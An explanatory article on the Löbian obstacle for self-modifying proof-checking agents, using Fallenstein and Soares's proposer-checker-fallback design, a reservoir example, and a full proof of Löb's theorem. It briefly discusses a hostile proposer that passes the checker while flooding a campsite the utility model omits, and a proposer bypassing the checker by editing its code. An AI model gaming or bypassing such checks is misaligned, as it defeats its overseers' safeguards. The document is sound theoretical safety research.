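# How the Löbian obstacle returns when a proof-checking agent approves successors with checkers of their own

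## How does a proof-checking agent decide what to do, and what must it trust?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in the theory of self-modifying agents, which are programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to carry on their work. It arises for agents that depart from a safe default only when they have a valid proof, from a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, that the departure is acceptable. Such an agent also needs a proof before it builds a successor. If the successor acts on proofs from the same axioms, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the most natural proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013.

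Such an agent is attractive because people need to understand only a small part of it. A clever component that nobody fully understands searches for good actions, and a small, simple component checks its work. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces the idea to LCF, a proof program that Robin Milner described in 1972, some forty years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. In LCF, an untrusted front end produces evidence and a small trusted checker validates it.

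### The agent and its parts

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, define the agent precisely. It makes a single observation o from a finite set O, then takes a single action a from a finite set A. A policy is a function from observations to actions. An action includes both outward behaviour, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards, so rewriting its own code counts as an action, and so does leaving the code unchanged.

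For each observation o and action a, the function EU gives the expected utility EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1. This is the average value of the possible results, weighted by probability. EU contains nearly all of the agent's model of the world. The agent doesn't have to calculate EU and needs only a definition of it in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it.

Alongside EU there is a fallback policy π_fb, which fixes a default action for every observation. "Do nothing" is the obvious choice. The proposer σ (Fallenstein and Soares call it the "suggester") is a deterministic algorithm that tries to improve on the default. It takes the observation and returns either an error or an action together with what purports to be a formal proof of

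EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

This sentence is called the target theorem, a term from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The checker (their "verifier") tests whether the proof is valid in a fixed theory T, for instance ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If it is invalid, or if the proposer returned an error, the agent takes π_fb(o).

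Fallenstein and Soares write sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb) for the policy that results, with "sv" for suggester and verifier:

- sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb)(o) = a, if σ(o) consists of a and a valid proof in T of EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o));
- sv_T(EU, σ, π_fb)(o) = π_fb(o), in every other case.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) uses the same architecture and calls agents with such a fallback "meliorizing" because they try to improve on a default. An action only has to be at least as good as the fallback, so one that ties with it also passes.

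### One decision, step by step

A hypothetical agent controls the gate of a small reservoir and observes that the reservoir is nearly full. It can keep the gate shut (its fallback), open it a quarter, or open it fully. EU treats rain and dry weather as equally likely.

| Action | Value if dry | Value if it rains | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shut (fallback) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Open a quarter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
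| Open fully | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose the proposer returns "open a quarter" with a proof. The proof starts from the definition of EU, derives that opening a quarter is worth ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7 and that keeping the gate shut is worth 0.5, and ends with the line EU(o, quarter) ≥ EU(o, shut). (A real formal proof would be far longer, because it would reduce the arithmetic to the axioms.) The checker confirms that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and that the last line is the target theorem, so the agent opens the gate a quarter.

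Suppose the proposer returns "open fully" with a proof that contains the line ½ × 0.0 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. No axiom or earlier line justifies it, so the checker rejects the proof. The gate stays shut, and the agent gets 0.5 instead of the 0.2 it would have got by opening fully.

The rule can make the agent miss good actions. If the proposer had returned "open a quarter" with the same sort of slip in its proof, the checker would also have rejected it, and the agent would have missed a gain of 0.2. Even a flawless proof of some other sentence, such as EU(o, full) ≥ 0, would be rejected because it doesn't end in the target theorem. And if there had been a fourth action worth 0.95, nothing would have required the proposer to find it. The design guarantees a minimum level of performance, and any improvement on that depends on the proposer. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to a phrase of the AI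 researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a machine that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback and the checker make the agent almost certainly not destructive, and the proposer is responsible for making it probably beneficial.

### Why the agent never does worse than its fallback

The argument for the floor is short enough to give in full.

1. Fix any observation o, and let a be the action the agent takes. By the way the agent works, either a is the fallback action π_fb(o), or the checker accepted a proof of the target theorem for a.
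2. If a is the fallback action, then EU(o, a) and EU(o, π_fb(o)) are the same number, and the inequality holds trivially.
3. If the checker accepted a proof, then the proof is valid, so EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)) is a theorem of T.
4. The theorems of T are true. So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

Step 4 is the only step that relies on T's theorems being true. The earlier steps concern just what the agent's program does and which proofs exist. In step 4 we infer that the inequality holds because T proves it, and a person who doubts T has no reason to accept that inference. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge this by offering the conclusion to anyone who believes what T proves.

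### What "trusting the checker" amounts to

People who say that they trust the checker may mean any of three things, and each can fail while the other two hold.

They may mean that the program accepts only valid proofs in T, which is what step 3 needs. This is a claim about ordinary software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system must allow a mechanical procedure to settle whether a given list of formulas is a proof. A checker can therefore be a short program that people can read, test or verify. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, describes the LCF tradition as forcing every proof, step by step, through a simple deductive system. A bug could still be fatal, because if the checker accepted the false sum above, the gate would no longer block anything.

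They may also mean that T's theorems are true, as step 4 requires. If T contains a hidden contradiction, every sentence follows from it, so there is a valid proof in T that 0.2 ≥ 0.5. If the proposer comes across that proof, a bug-free checker correctly accepts it, and the agent opens the gate fully. Inspecting the checker's code would not reveal the fault, which lies in T. Mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is free of contradictions, but that is a judgement about ZFC and has nothing to do with the quality of any program.

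The four steps don't use the remaining claim, that EU describes the right thing. They end in an inequality between two values of EU, which is only as good a guide to action as EU itself. Suppose the real chance of rain is one in ten, not one in two. Keeping the gate shut then has a true expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and opening it a quarter has one of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. The agent still has a valid proof from true axioms, so it opens the gate and does worse in expectation than its fallback. The same can happen if the probabilities are right but the values leave out something people care about.

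Working proof systems have this last gap too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the answers of z3, an automatic solver on which the program-verification tool Verus depends. A certificate for one of z3's answers establishes that the solver's query has no solution, but not that the query correctly expresses the problem Verus was meant to check, so the project validated the last stage of the translation separately. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a language for scientific claims in which an untrusted producer supplies certificates and a trusted pipeline checks them. Its list of things the checker does not establish includes the suitability of the background theory and the faithfulness of the step from prose to formula. Neither system is an agent choosing actions, but the first of these limits corresponds to doubts about T, and the second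 to doubts about EU.

### Why nothing depends on the proposer

None of the four steps depends on how the proposer found its action or its proof. Step 1 splits the cases by what the checker did, and steps 3 and 4 concern the proof itself, which is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. The conclusion therefore holds for every σ, including a search through all possible proofs in order of length, a random generator, and a program whose designer wants to harm the agent. In Amin's version of the pattern, the proposer may likewise be a human, a language model or a search procedure.

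The set-up still requires two things of the proposer. First, it must return something, which a time limit would ensure, because an agent whose proposer runs forever never acts. Second, it must be unable to bypass the checker, for example by altering the checker's code or operating the gate directly. Both conditions depend on how the engineer connects the parts, and they can hold for any kind of proposer.

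However, the guarantee covers only what EU counts. Often several actions satisfy the target theorem, and the proposer then determines which one the agent takes. Suppose opening a side channel is also worth 0.7 according to EU, but floods a campsite that EU leaves out. A hostile proposer can pick the side channel and supply a valid proof that it satisfies the inequality. So the guarantee holds even if the proposer is hostile, but the proposer's character may greatly affect anything the guarantee doesn't cover.

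### The logic the argument needs

We can state step 4 more exactly with a few terms from logic. A theory, or formal system, consists of axioms and rules of inference. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, has axioms such as "x + 0 = x" and a principle of induction. A proof in a theory is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, "x + 0 = x" followed by "1 + 0 = 1" is a proof of "1 + 0 = 1". Logicians write T ⊢ φ, or say that T proves φ, when there is a proof of φ in T.

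Kurt Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a theory about numbers can express facts about proofs. Any mechanical coding will do. For example, if the symbols "0", "=" and "1" are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the formula "0 = 1" can be coded as 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250, and factorising 2250 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded as a (huge) number in the same way. "p is a proof of φ" then becomes a relation between two numbers that a computer can check. In the lecture slides *Gödel II*, Norrish writes this relation as Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝), where ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ.

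The formula □_T φ then means that some number p codes a proof of φ in T. For example, □_T(1 + 0 = 1) is true when T is Peano arithmetic, because the code of the two-line proof above is such a p. □_T φ is itself a formula of arithmetic, so it can occur as a line in a proof.

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. We write this as ¬□_T(0 = 1), which means that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1". T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "7 is an even number" is unsound, but it is consistent because it cannot prove the negation of that axiom.

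Soundness is harder to write down as a formula than consistency, because it concerns the truth of infinitely many theorems at once, and truth, unlike provability, has no definition inside the theory that it concerns. The usual substitute is the reflection schema, a list of axioms with one for each formula φ:

□_T φ → φ.

In the reservoir example, one instance is "if T proves that opening the gate a quarter is at least as good as keeping it shut, then opening it a quarter is at least as good". De Coster (2021), in *Axiomatic truth theories and reflection principles*, describes such principles as expressing soundness partially. Each axiom covers a single formula, and none of them states that everything T proves is true.

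Reasoning in T is different from reasoning about T. Someone who derives 0.7 ≥ 0.5 from T's axioms is reasoning in T, while someone who argues in ordinary mathematical prose that T has no proof of 0 = 1 is reasoning about T, from outside. The two are easy to confuse because the coding makes ¬□_T(0 = 1) a sentence of T's own language. But a theory may be able to express a fact about itself and still be unable to prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the classic example, a sentence Gödel found for theories such as Peano arithmetic that amounts to a statement of its own unprovability. The theory cannot prove the sentence, but someone reasoning from outside can see that it is true.

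Fallenstein and Soares make the four-step argument from outside T, relying on their own belief that T's theorems are true. The agent does not need to prove in T that they are, because its program carries out the action once it has checked that the proof is valid. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, says that an agent that acts on its proofs must have a "metalogical belief" that they are sound, although it cannot prove that they are. The post claims that this belief removes the obstacle, since it extends to proofs that other agents supply. That is doubtful, because the agent needs a proof in T that a successor with a checker will do well enough before it may build one, and a belief held outside T cannot be a line in that proof. The proof has to include the counterpart of step 4 as a formula. If the successor's checker also uses T, that formula is □_T φ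 → φ, which by Löb's theorem T proves only when it already proves φ.

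## What must the agent prove before it may build a successor with its own checker?

An agent that could work out in advance everything its successor would do would not need that formula. Suppose both agents use T. For each observation the successor might make, the parent could run the successor's proposer to get an action and a proof, then check the proof with its own checker. Each proof that passed would be a proof in T, so the parent could copy it into its own argument and conclude that the action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. It would not have to assume that proofs in T are trustworthy in general, because it would have gone through each of the successor's proofs itself.

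This works only for very simple successors. If the reservoir agent's successor reads 300 on/off sensors, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible observations, and the parent would have to run the successor's proposer on all of them before acting.

### Why the parent has to reason about the design

The method would also fail with only a small number of observations. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a parent able to check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know the successor's actions, so the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

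Taken literally, the argument doesn't quite prove its conclusion, because a slow parent with enough time could run a fast successor's program to the end and get the same answers. But the parent has to decide now whether to build the successor, and it wants the successor to do thinking that it has no time to do itself. So it needs a way to approve the design before that thinking has happened.

People also run systems whose exact actions they can't predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make (Yudkowsky, 2016, *Vingean reflection*). They knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it would play to win. The task gets harder as the successor's freedom grows. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a "smart" military drone, which engineers could plausibly verify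 against fixed rules of engagement with present techniques, with an artificial general that must run a whole war and will devise strategies nobody listed beforehand.

The standard theory of rational choice hides the difficulty because it assumes that an agent is logically omniscient, or knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows its successor's program, it also knows all of the successor's actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that for this agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing exactly which policy its future self will follow. Studying the problem therefore requires a different model. The paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015) reviews work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. Its abstract acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but describes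 proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning currently available.

In a proof, the Vingean principle means that the parent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". It may prove that for every observation, whatever action the successor takes is at least as good as the successor's fallback. It shouldn't need to prove that the successor will open the gate a quarter of the way after a high gauge reading.

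### Four premises

Suppose the parent has observed o, and its proposer suggests an action a that installs a new policy π′. A prime marks whatever belongs to the successor. It will make an observation o′ and take an action a′, and EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility of doing so. The successor has the parent's architecture, with a proposer σ′, a fallback policy π′_fb and a checker for a theory T′:

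π′ = sv_T′(EU′, σ′, π′_fb).

Fallenstein and Soares also include an error case, written ∗, for possible failures before the successor acts. In this case, the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, for example because the hardware is damaged, and the agent no longer simply observes something and then carries out its chosen action. The error case has probability P′(∗) and value EU′_∗. Each observation o′ has probability P′(o′), and these probabilities and P′(∗) add up to 1.

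Installing π′ is an action like any other, so the parent needs a proof in T of the usual target theorem, EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)). The derivation uses four premises, and T must prove each of them.

**The value equation.** The value of installing the successor is the average of what happens next:

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over all observations o′. The expression π′(o′) stands for whatever the successor will do after o′, which the parent doesn't have to know.

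**The fallback condition.** Now replace the successor's actual choices with those of its fallback policy. The total must still be at least as high as the value of the parent's own fallback:

P′(∗) × EU′_∗ + Σ P′(o′) × EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

Here the parent does have to reason about particular choices, but they are those of a simple default such as "keep the gate shut".

**The code lemma.** Let φ(o′, a′) be short for the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)), which is the successor's target theorem. Then

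for every o′: π′(o′) = π′_fb(o′), or □_T′ φ(o′, π′(o′)).

In words, the successor either falls back or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good as falling back. The parent can prove this by checking the two branches of the successor's program. The formula inside the box names a specific action. For example, if the successor responds to a high reading by opening the gate a quarter of the way, its proof ends in EU′(high, quarter) ≥ EU′(high, shut). The parent reasons beforehand, so it knows only that some sentence of this form will have a proof.

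**The reflection premise.** What T′ proves about such inequalities is true:

for every o′ and a′: □_T′ φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′).

This is the reflection schema for T′, with a variable added. Each axiom of the simple schema covers a single sentence, and the parent can't tell which sentence it will need because it doesn't know which action will come up. Fallenstein and Soares therefore assume that, for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n). Since there are finitely many observations and actions, they can code each pair (o′, a′) as a number. They assume the schema for every formula with one free variable in the language of set theory, although the derivation uses it only for φ.

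### The derivation

1. Take any observation o′. By the code lemma, the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ of φ(o′, π′(o′)).
2. If it takes its fallback action, then EU′(o′, π′(o′)) and EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) are the same number.
3. If it has a proof, the reflection premise gives φ(o′, π′(o′)), which means that EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).
4. So that inequality holds for every o′. Multiply each side by P′(o′), which is never negative, add up over all observations, and add P′(∗) × EU′_∗ to both sides. The total for the successor's actual choices is at least the total for its fallback choices.
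5. By the value equation, the first total is EU(o, a). By the fallback condition, the second is at least EU(o, π_fb(o)). So EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)), which is the target theorem.

Steps 1 to 3 repeat the argument that convinces people that the original agent never does worse than its fallback, but here the parent makes the argument inside T and about the successor. Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent that could justify a successor of its own kind in this way, by the same reasoning that justified the agent itself.

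### An example with numbers

The reservoir agent's fallback is to keep the gate shut, which is worth 0.50. Its proposer suggests installing a new control program that has a better proposer. With probability 0.1, a power surge corrupts the controller during the change, which is worth 0.2. With probability 0.6, the new program is installed and reads a high level on a gauge, and its fallback is then worth 0.5. With probability 0.3, it is installed and reads a low level, and its fallback is then worth 0.7.

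| What happens next | Probability | Value if the successor falls back | Value if it proves a better action after a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power surge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High reading | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low reading | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weighted total | | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The fallback column gives 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.53, which is at least 0.50, so the fallback condition holds. The other three premises also hold, so the parent may install the program. Later the gauge reads high, and the successor's proposer finds an action worth 0.8 and a proof that 0.8 ≥ 0.5. Installing the successor was therefore worth 0.02 + 0.48 + 0.21 = 0.71.

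The parent proves that the total is at least 0.53 whatever the successor finds, which is enough. The figure 0.8 doesn't appear in the proof, and the parent doesn't need to know that a better action exists, or that the successor would look for one after a high reading rather than a low one.

However, the parent's ignorance means it can credit the successor only with the value of its fallback. Suppose the probability of a power surge were 0.2 and the two readings kept their ratio of two to one. The fallback total would then be about 0.49, which is below 0.50, so the derivation would fail. In this example it works only if the probability of a surge is at most 2/11, about 18 per cent. With the better action after a high reading, the successor would be worth about 0.65, but to use that figure the parent would have to prove something about what the new proposer will find, and it generally can't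 do that for a successor smarter than itself.

So the license sets a minimum standard for the successor but doesn't identify the best one available. *Embedded Agency* notes a similar limit on the research as a whole, where results about trusting successors cover only restricted decision procedures, such as aiming for an acceptable level of value.

### World, code and logic

The four premises differ in what the parent has to examine in order to prove them.

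| Premise | What it concerns | What the parent has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Value equation | The world | Whether action a installs π′, and what can happen next |
| Fallback condition | The world | How well the new default would do, including the risk of an error |
| Code lemma | The successor's code | The two branches of its program |
| Reflection premise | Logic | T′, and nothing else |

The value equation and the fallback condition, which Fallenstein and Soares describe as assumptions about the environment, are actually about the agent's model of the environment, EU and EU′. A proof of them is therefore only as good a guide to the environment as that model is.

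To prove the code lemma, the parent needs to show only that the successor's checker accepts nothing except valid proofs in T′, which is ordinary program verification. It doesn't need to show that T′ is sound or even consistent. Even if T′ contained a contradiction, the successor would still act against its fallback only when a proof in T′ exists, because its program requires one.

The reflection premise is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs, not about reservoirs or programs, so no gauge reading or test run could establish it.

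### Soares's version, in which the installation may fail

The value equation combines several facts about the world. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* separates them by placing the agent in a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The parent's observation is a node O and its action is a node A. A can influence other nodes, including A′, where a second agent acts after making its own observation O′. The parent builds a successor by choosing an action that makes A′ behave like a particular program.

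The expression do(A := a) means that we set A to a by intervening, which is different from merely learning that A has that value. With U for utility and E for expected value, the target theorem becomes

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

Soares first assumes that the installation is certain to work. In addition to the code lemma, the reflection schema and a condition on the new fallback, T has to prove that

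P[A′ = π′(O′) | O = o, do(A := a)] = 1,

which means that if the parent takes action a, the second node is sure to act as the program π′ would. The expected utility of a then equals the expected utility of setting A′ to π′(O′). Soares splits this into one term for each possible observation, uses the code lemma and the reflection schema to show that no term falls below the corresponding fallback term, and adds the terms up again. In the reservoir example the row for the power surge would disappear, the two readings would have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the new fallback would be worth about 0.57.

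Few real installations are certain to work. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents that are trying to control the same node. He therefore drops the requirement of certainty and builds the risk into the fallback condition:

P(fail) × E[U | fail] + P(success) × E[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

Everything on the left assumes that the parent has observed o and taken action a. "Success" means that A′ = π′(O′), and "fail" means that A′ ≠ π′(O′). The rest of the proof is almost unchanged. Soares then shows that this proof is the earlier one in other notation, with P(fail) replacing P′(∗) and E[U | fail] replacing EU′_∗.

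Under this translation, an error means that the second node does something other than what π′ would have done. A corrupted copy that still chooses the same action therefore counts as a success.

Under the relaxed condition, the parent also needn't prove that the installation is likely to work. Suppose a failed installation left the old program running, with a value of 0.5. With a 90 per cent chance of failure, the fallback total would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.57, or about 0.51, and the condition would still hold. When failure was worth only 0.2, a 20 per cent chance of it was already too high.

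Soares's proof also allows more variety among successors, which don't have to share the parent's program or even its exact architecture, as long as T can prove the code lemma about them.

Soares's example is Botworld, a simulated grid world that he and Fallenstein designed, in which robots run on processors of limited speed and can build other robots. He turns it into a causal graph with nodes for every square at every time step, for every robot, and for every tick of a robot's processor. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that a robot it builds will run the program it writes, so an agent can prove the premises about installation in at least one fully specified environment. Soares also lists the reflection schema among the statements that some agents in such a graph can prove. But the schema is not about squares or robots, and whether T proves it depends only on T and T′.

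### What the parent still has to trust

The parent's proof, like the argument for the original agent, stays the same whichever proposer σ′ it installs. The successor's choices π′(o′) depend on σ′, but the parent reasons about them only inside a quantifier. The code lemma holds for every σ′, and the fallback condition and the reflection premise don't involve σ′. The parent can therefore approve a successor without understanding how σ′ works.

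T′ cannot drop out in the same way. Suppose T′ contains a hidden contradiction that yields a valid proof for opening the gate fully after a high reading, when doing so is really worth 0.1. Installing the successor is then worth 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.29, less than the 0.50 of doing nothing. The value equation, the fallback condition and the code lemma are all true in this case, but the target theorem is false. Those three premises alone therefore do not imply the theorem, and the parent also needs some premise about the truth of what T′ proves.

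That premise also has to be general. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the inference we want an agent to make: my successor reasons much as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts this with an easier case, in which one agent only has to endorse another's judgement about one particular action. An agent that hands over control has to affirm every judgement its successor might make, including those about situations neither has met.

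The original agent could leave the belief that T is sound to its designers. Once it builds a successor with a checker, it must itself prove in T that the successor's theory, T′, is sound. Dividing the agent into a proposer and a checker has moved the Löbian obstacle to this proof, which Löb's theorem blocks when T′ is the same theory as T. This case is common, because even an agent that opens the gate a quarter and changes nothing else has a successor, itself at the next step, that still uses T.

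## Why can the agent neither prove nor safely assume that its own theory is sound?

By Löb's theorem, T proves □_T φ → φ, a case of its own reflection schema, if and only if T proves φ. One direction is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. The other direction is surprising, because it means that if T does not prove φ, it cannot even prove that φ would be true if T proved it.

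The theorem holds for any theory that contains enough arithmetic to reason about coded proofs and whose axioms a program can recognise. Peano arithmetic and ZFC qualify, as would any stronger theory of this kind that an agent's designers might choose.

### Three properties of provability and a sentence about itself

In the proof, □ is short for □_T. The argument uses three properties of provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions.

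- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ is a particular number, and T can carry out the computation that confirms it.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can put one after the other and add the line ψ, and T proves that this always works.
- Internal necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. Necessitation is a fact about T that we can see from outside. This is the same fact as a formula that T proves.

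Necessitation doesn't mean that T proves φ → □φ. That formula means that if φ is true, T has a proof of φ, which is false when φ is a true sentence that T can't prove.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. The diagonal lemma supplies it by showing that for any formula F(x) with one variable, there is a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝). To construct D, let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number n in place of the variable in the formula with code n. A program can compute s, so T can express it. Let g be the code of the formula F(s(x)), and let D be the sentence F(s(g)). D is what we get by putting g into the formula with code g, so s(g) is the code of D. T can therefore prove that D is equivalent to F(⌜D⌝).

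The proof of Löb's theorem applies the lemma to the formula F(x), "if T proves the sentence with code x, then φ". This gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ ("if T proves L, then φ").

L resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose that sentence is true. Then its "if" part holds, so the moon is made of cheese. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is what the sentence says, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Theories like T avoid the paradox because they can't define truth for their own sentences. They can define provability, but replacing "true" with "provable" normally breaks the reasoning, because φ doesn't generally follow in T from "φ is provable". The reflection schema adds that inference, so the reasoning works again.

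### The proof of Löb's theorem

Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by distribution again.
6. □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
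9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The assumption is used only at line 8. T proves the first seven lines for every φ, and they show only that if L has a proof, then φ has one too. Without line 8, T can't get from there to φ itself.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which φ is the contradiction 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so in T the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. If T proves that statement, line 12 becomes 0 = 1, and T is inconsistent. T therefore proves its own consistency only if T is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement.

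### What becomes of the license when T′ is T

The parent's derivation needed T to prove the reflection premise, which for a successor with the same theory is

for every o′ and a′: □φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′),

where φ(o′, a′) is the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)). Let Φ be the single sentence "for every o′ and a′, φ(o′, a′)". A proof of Φ yields a proof of each φ(o′, a′) in one more step, and T proves this too. So T can argue that if Φ is provable, then every φ(o′, a′) is provable, and by the reflection premise every φ(o′, a′) is true. That is □Φ → Φ, and by Löb's theorem T then proves Φ.

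Φ means that after every observation, every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. Fallenstein and Soares write that this fallback would be "the worst of all possible policies". In the reservoir example, the successor's fallback after a high reading is worth 0.5 and opening the gate fully is worth 0.1. Both values can be derived in T from the definition of EU′, so T proves 0.1 < 0.5. If T also proves the reflection premise, it proves 0.1 ≥ 0.5 and is inconsistent.

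A consistent T can prove the premise only if it can also prove that no action is worse than the fallback. But a successor for which T can prove this would not need a checker, since its proposer couldn't choose anything harmful by the standard of EU′.

One might try a narrower premise. The parent doesn't need to trust proofs about every action, only the proof behind the action that the successor will actually take:

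for every o′: □φ(o′, π′(o′)) → φ(o′, π′(o′)).

By the same argument, if T proves this, it already proves that the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback after every observation. This time no contradiction follows, but the parent gains nothing, because the conclusion is the step it was trying to reach. It would need some other proof of that step, which would make reflection unnecessary.

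Other proofs sometimes exist. If the successor's proposer always returns an error, the parent can see this from the code and prove that the successor always falls back. If the proposer has a strict time limit, the parent can, in principle, run it on every observation. Löb's theorem allows both of these proofs but rules out the general argument, which would cover any proposer without examining what it will find. That general argument was the reason for having a checker.

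Even an agent that leaves its program unchanged can't use the general argument to show that the program will do at least as well as the fallback at the next step. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post on the results of a MIRI workshop, describes agents with a stricter rule, which must prove that everything they do is safe. Most such agents would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future. The post calls this "the AI suicide problem". An agent with a fallback would stay with its default instead, which is a milder failure but still leaves the agent hardly useful.

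### Accepting each proof without accepting every proof

The agent acts all the time on proofs from a theory that can't endorse its own proofs. This seems odd, but the explanation is that acting on a particular proof is different from endorsing an unknown one.

Take a particular number p and a particular sentence φ. T always proves

if p codes a proof of φ, then φ.

There are two cases. If p does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and so it proves the implication. If p doesn't code a proof of φ, T can establish that by computation, and an implication with a false "if" part is true. So T proves the statement for p = 0, for p = 1, and so on for every number. What it can't generally prove is the single statement

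for every p, if p codes a proof of φ, then φ.

In logic this is the same as "if some p codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ.

A proof is finite, so it can't work through infinitely many cases separately. To prove a statement about all numbers, T needs a general reason that covers them together. Here that reason would be that T's proofs are reliable, which T can't prove. Consistency is another example. If T is consistent, it can decode any given number n and prove that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, but it can't prove that no number codes such a proof.

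The agent has the easier task when it chooses its own action, because its checker has a definite list of formulas to go through. When it approves a successor, it has to decide before the successor's proposer has run, so it would have to conclude that an action is good just from the existence of a proof it hasn't seen.

Trust in T would help the parent only if its own proof could include the claim that T's proofs can be trusted. If T can't prove that claim, the obvious remedy is to add it to the axioms.

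### Adding trust as an axiom

The simplest way to assume soundness is to start with T and add the reflection schema for T. If T is sound, every new axiom is true, so the larger theory is sound as well. But the new axioms cover only proofs in T, and the larger theory has proofs that T doesn't have. An agent that uses the larger theory could approve successors that use T, but it would have the same trouble approving copies of itself as an agent that uses T.

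For that, the schema has to refer to the theory that contains it. The diagonal lemma makes this possible, even though we seem to need the whole theory before we can write down its axioms. For any e, we can write a program that lists the axioms of ZFC and, for every φ, the axiom "if the theory whose axioms program e lists proves φ, then φ". The trick that let L refer to its own code lets us choose e to be the code of this very program. The result is an ordinary theory, with axioms that a machine can recognise, for which T′ = T and the reflection premise holds by stipulation.

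Logicians can make stranger definitions of this kind precise. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein about an infinite sequence of theories, each defined by axioms about the next. Exactly one sequence fits this description. But a well-defined theory can still be inconsistent.

The self-trusting theory is inconsistent. One of its axioms is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is line 8 of the proof of Löb's theorem with 0 = 1 as φ. Four lines later, the theory proves 0 = 1. Any proposer that knows Löb's argument could write out this proof and then derive whatever target theorem it needs, so an agent with this theory is no safer than one with no checker.

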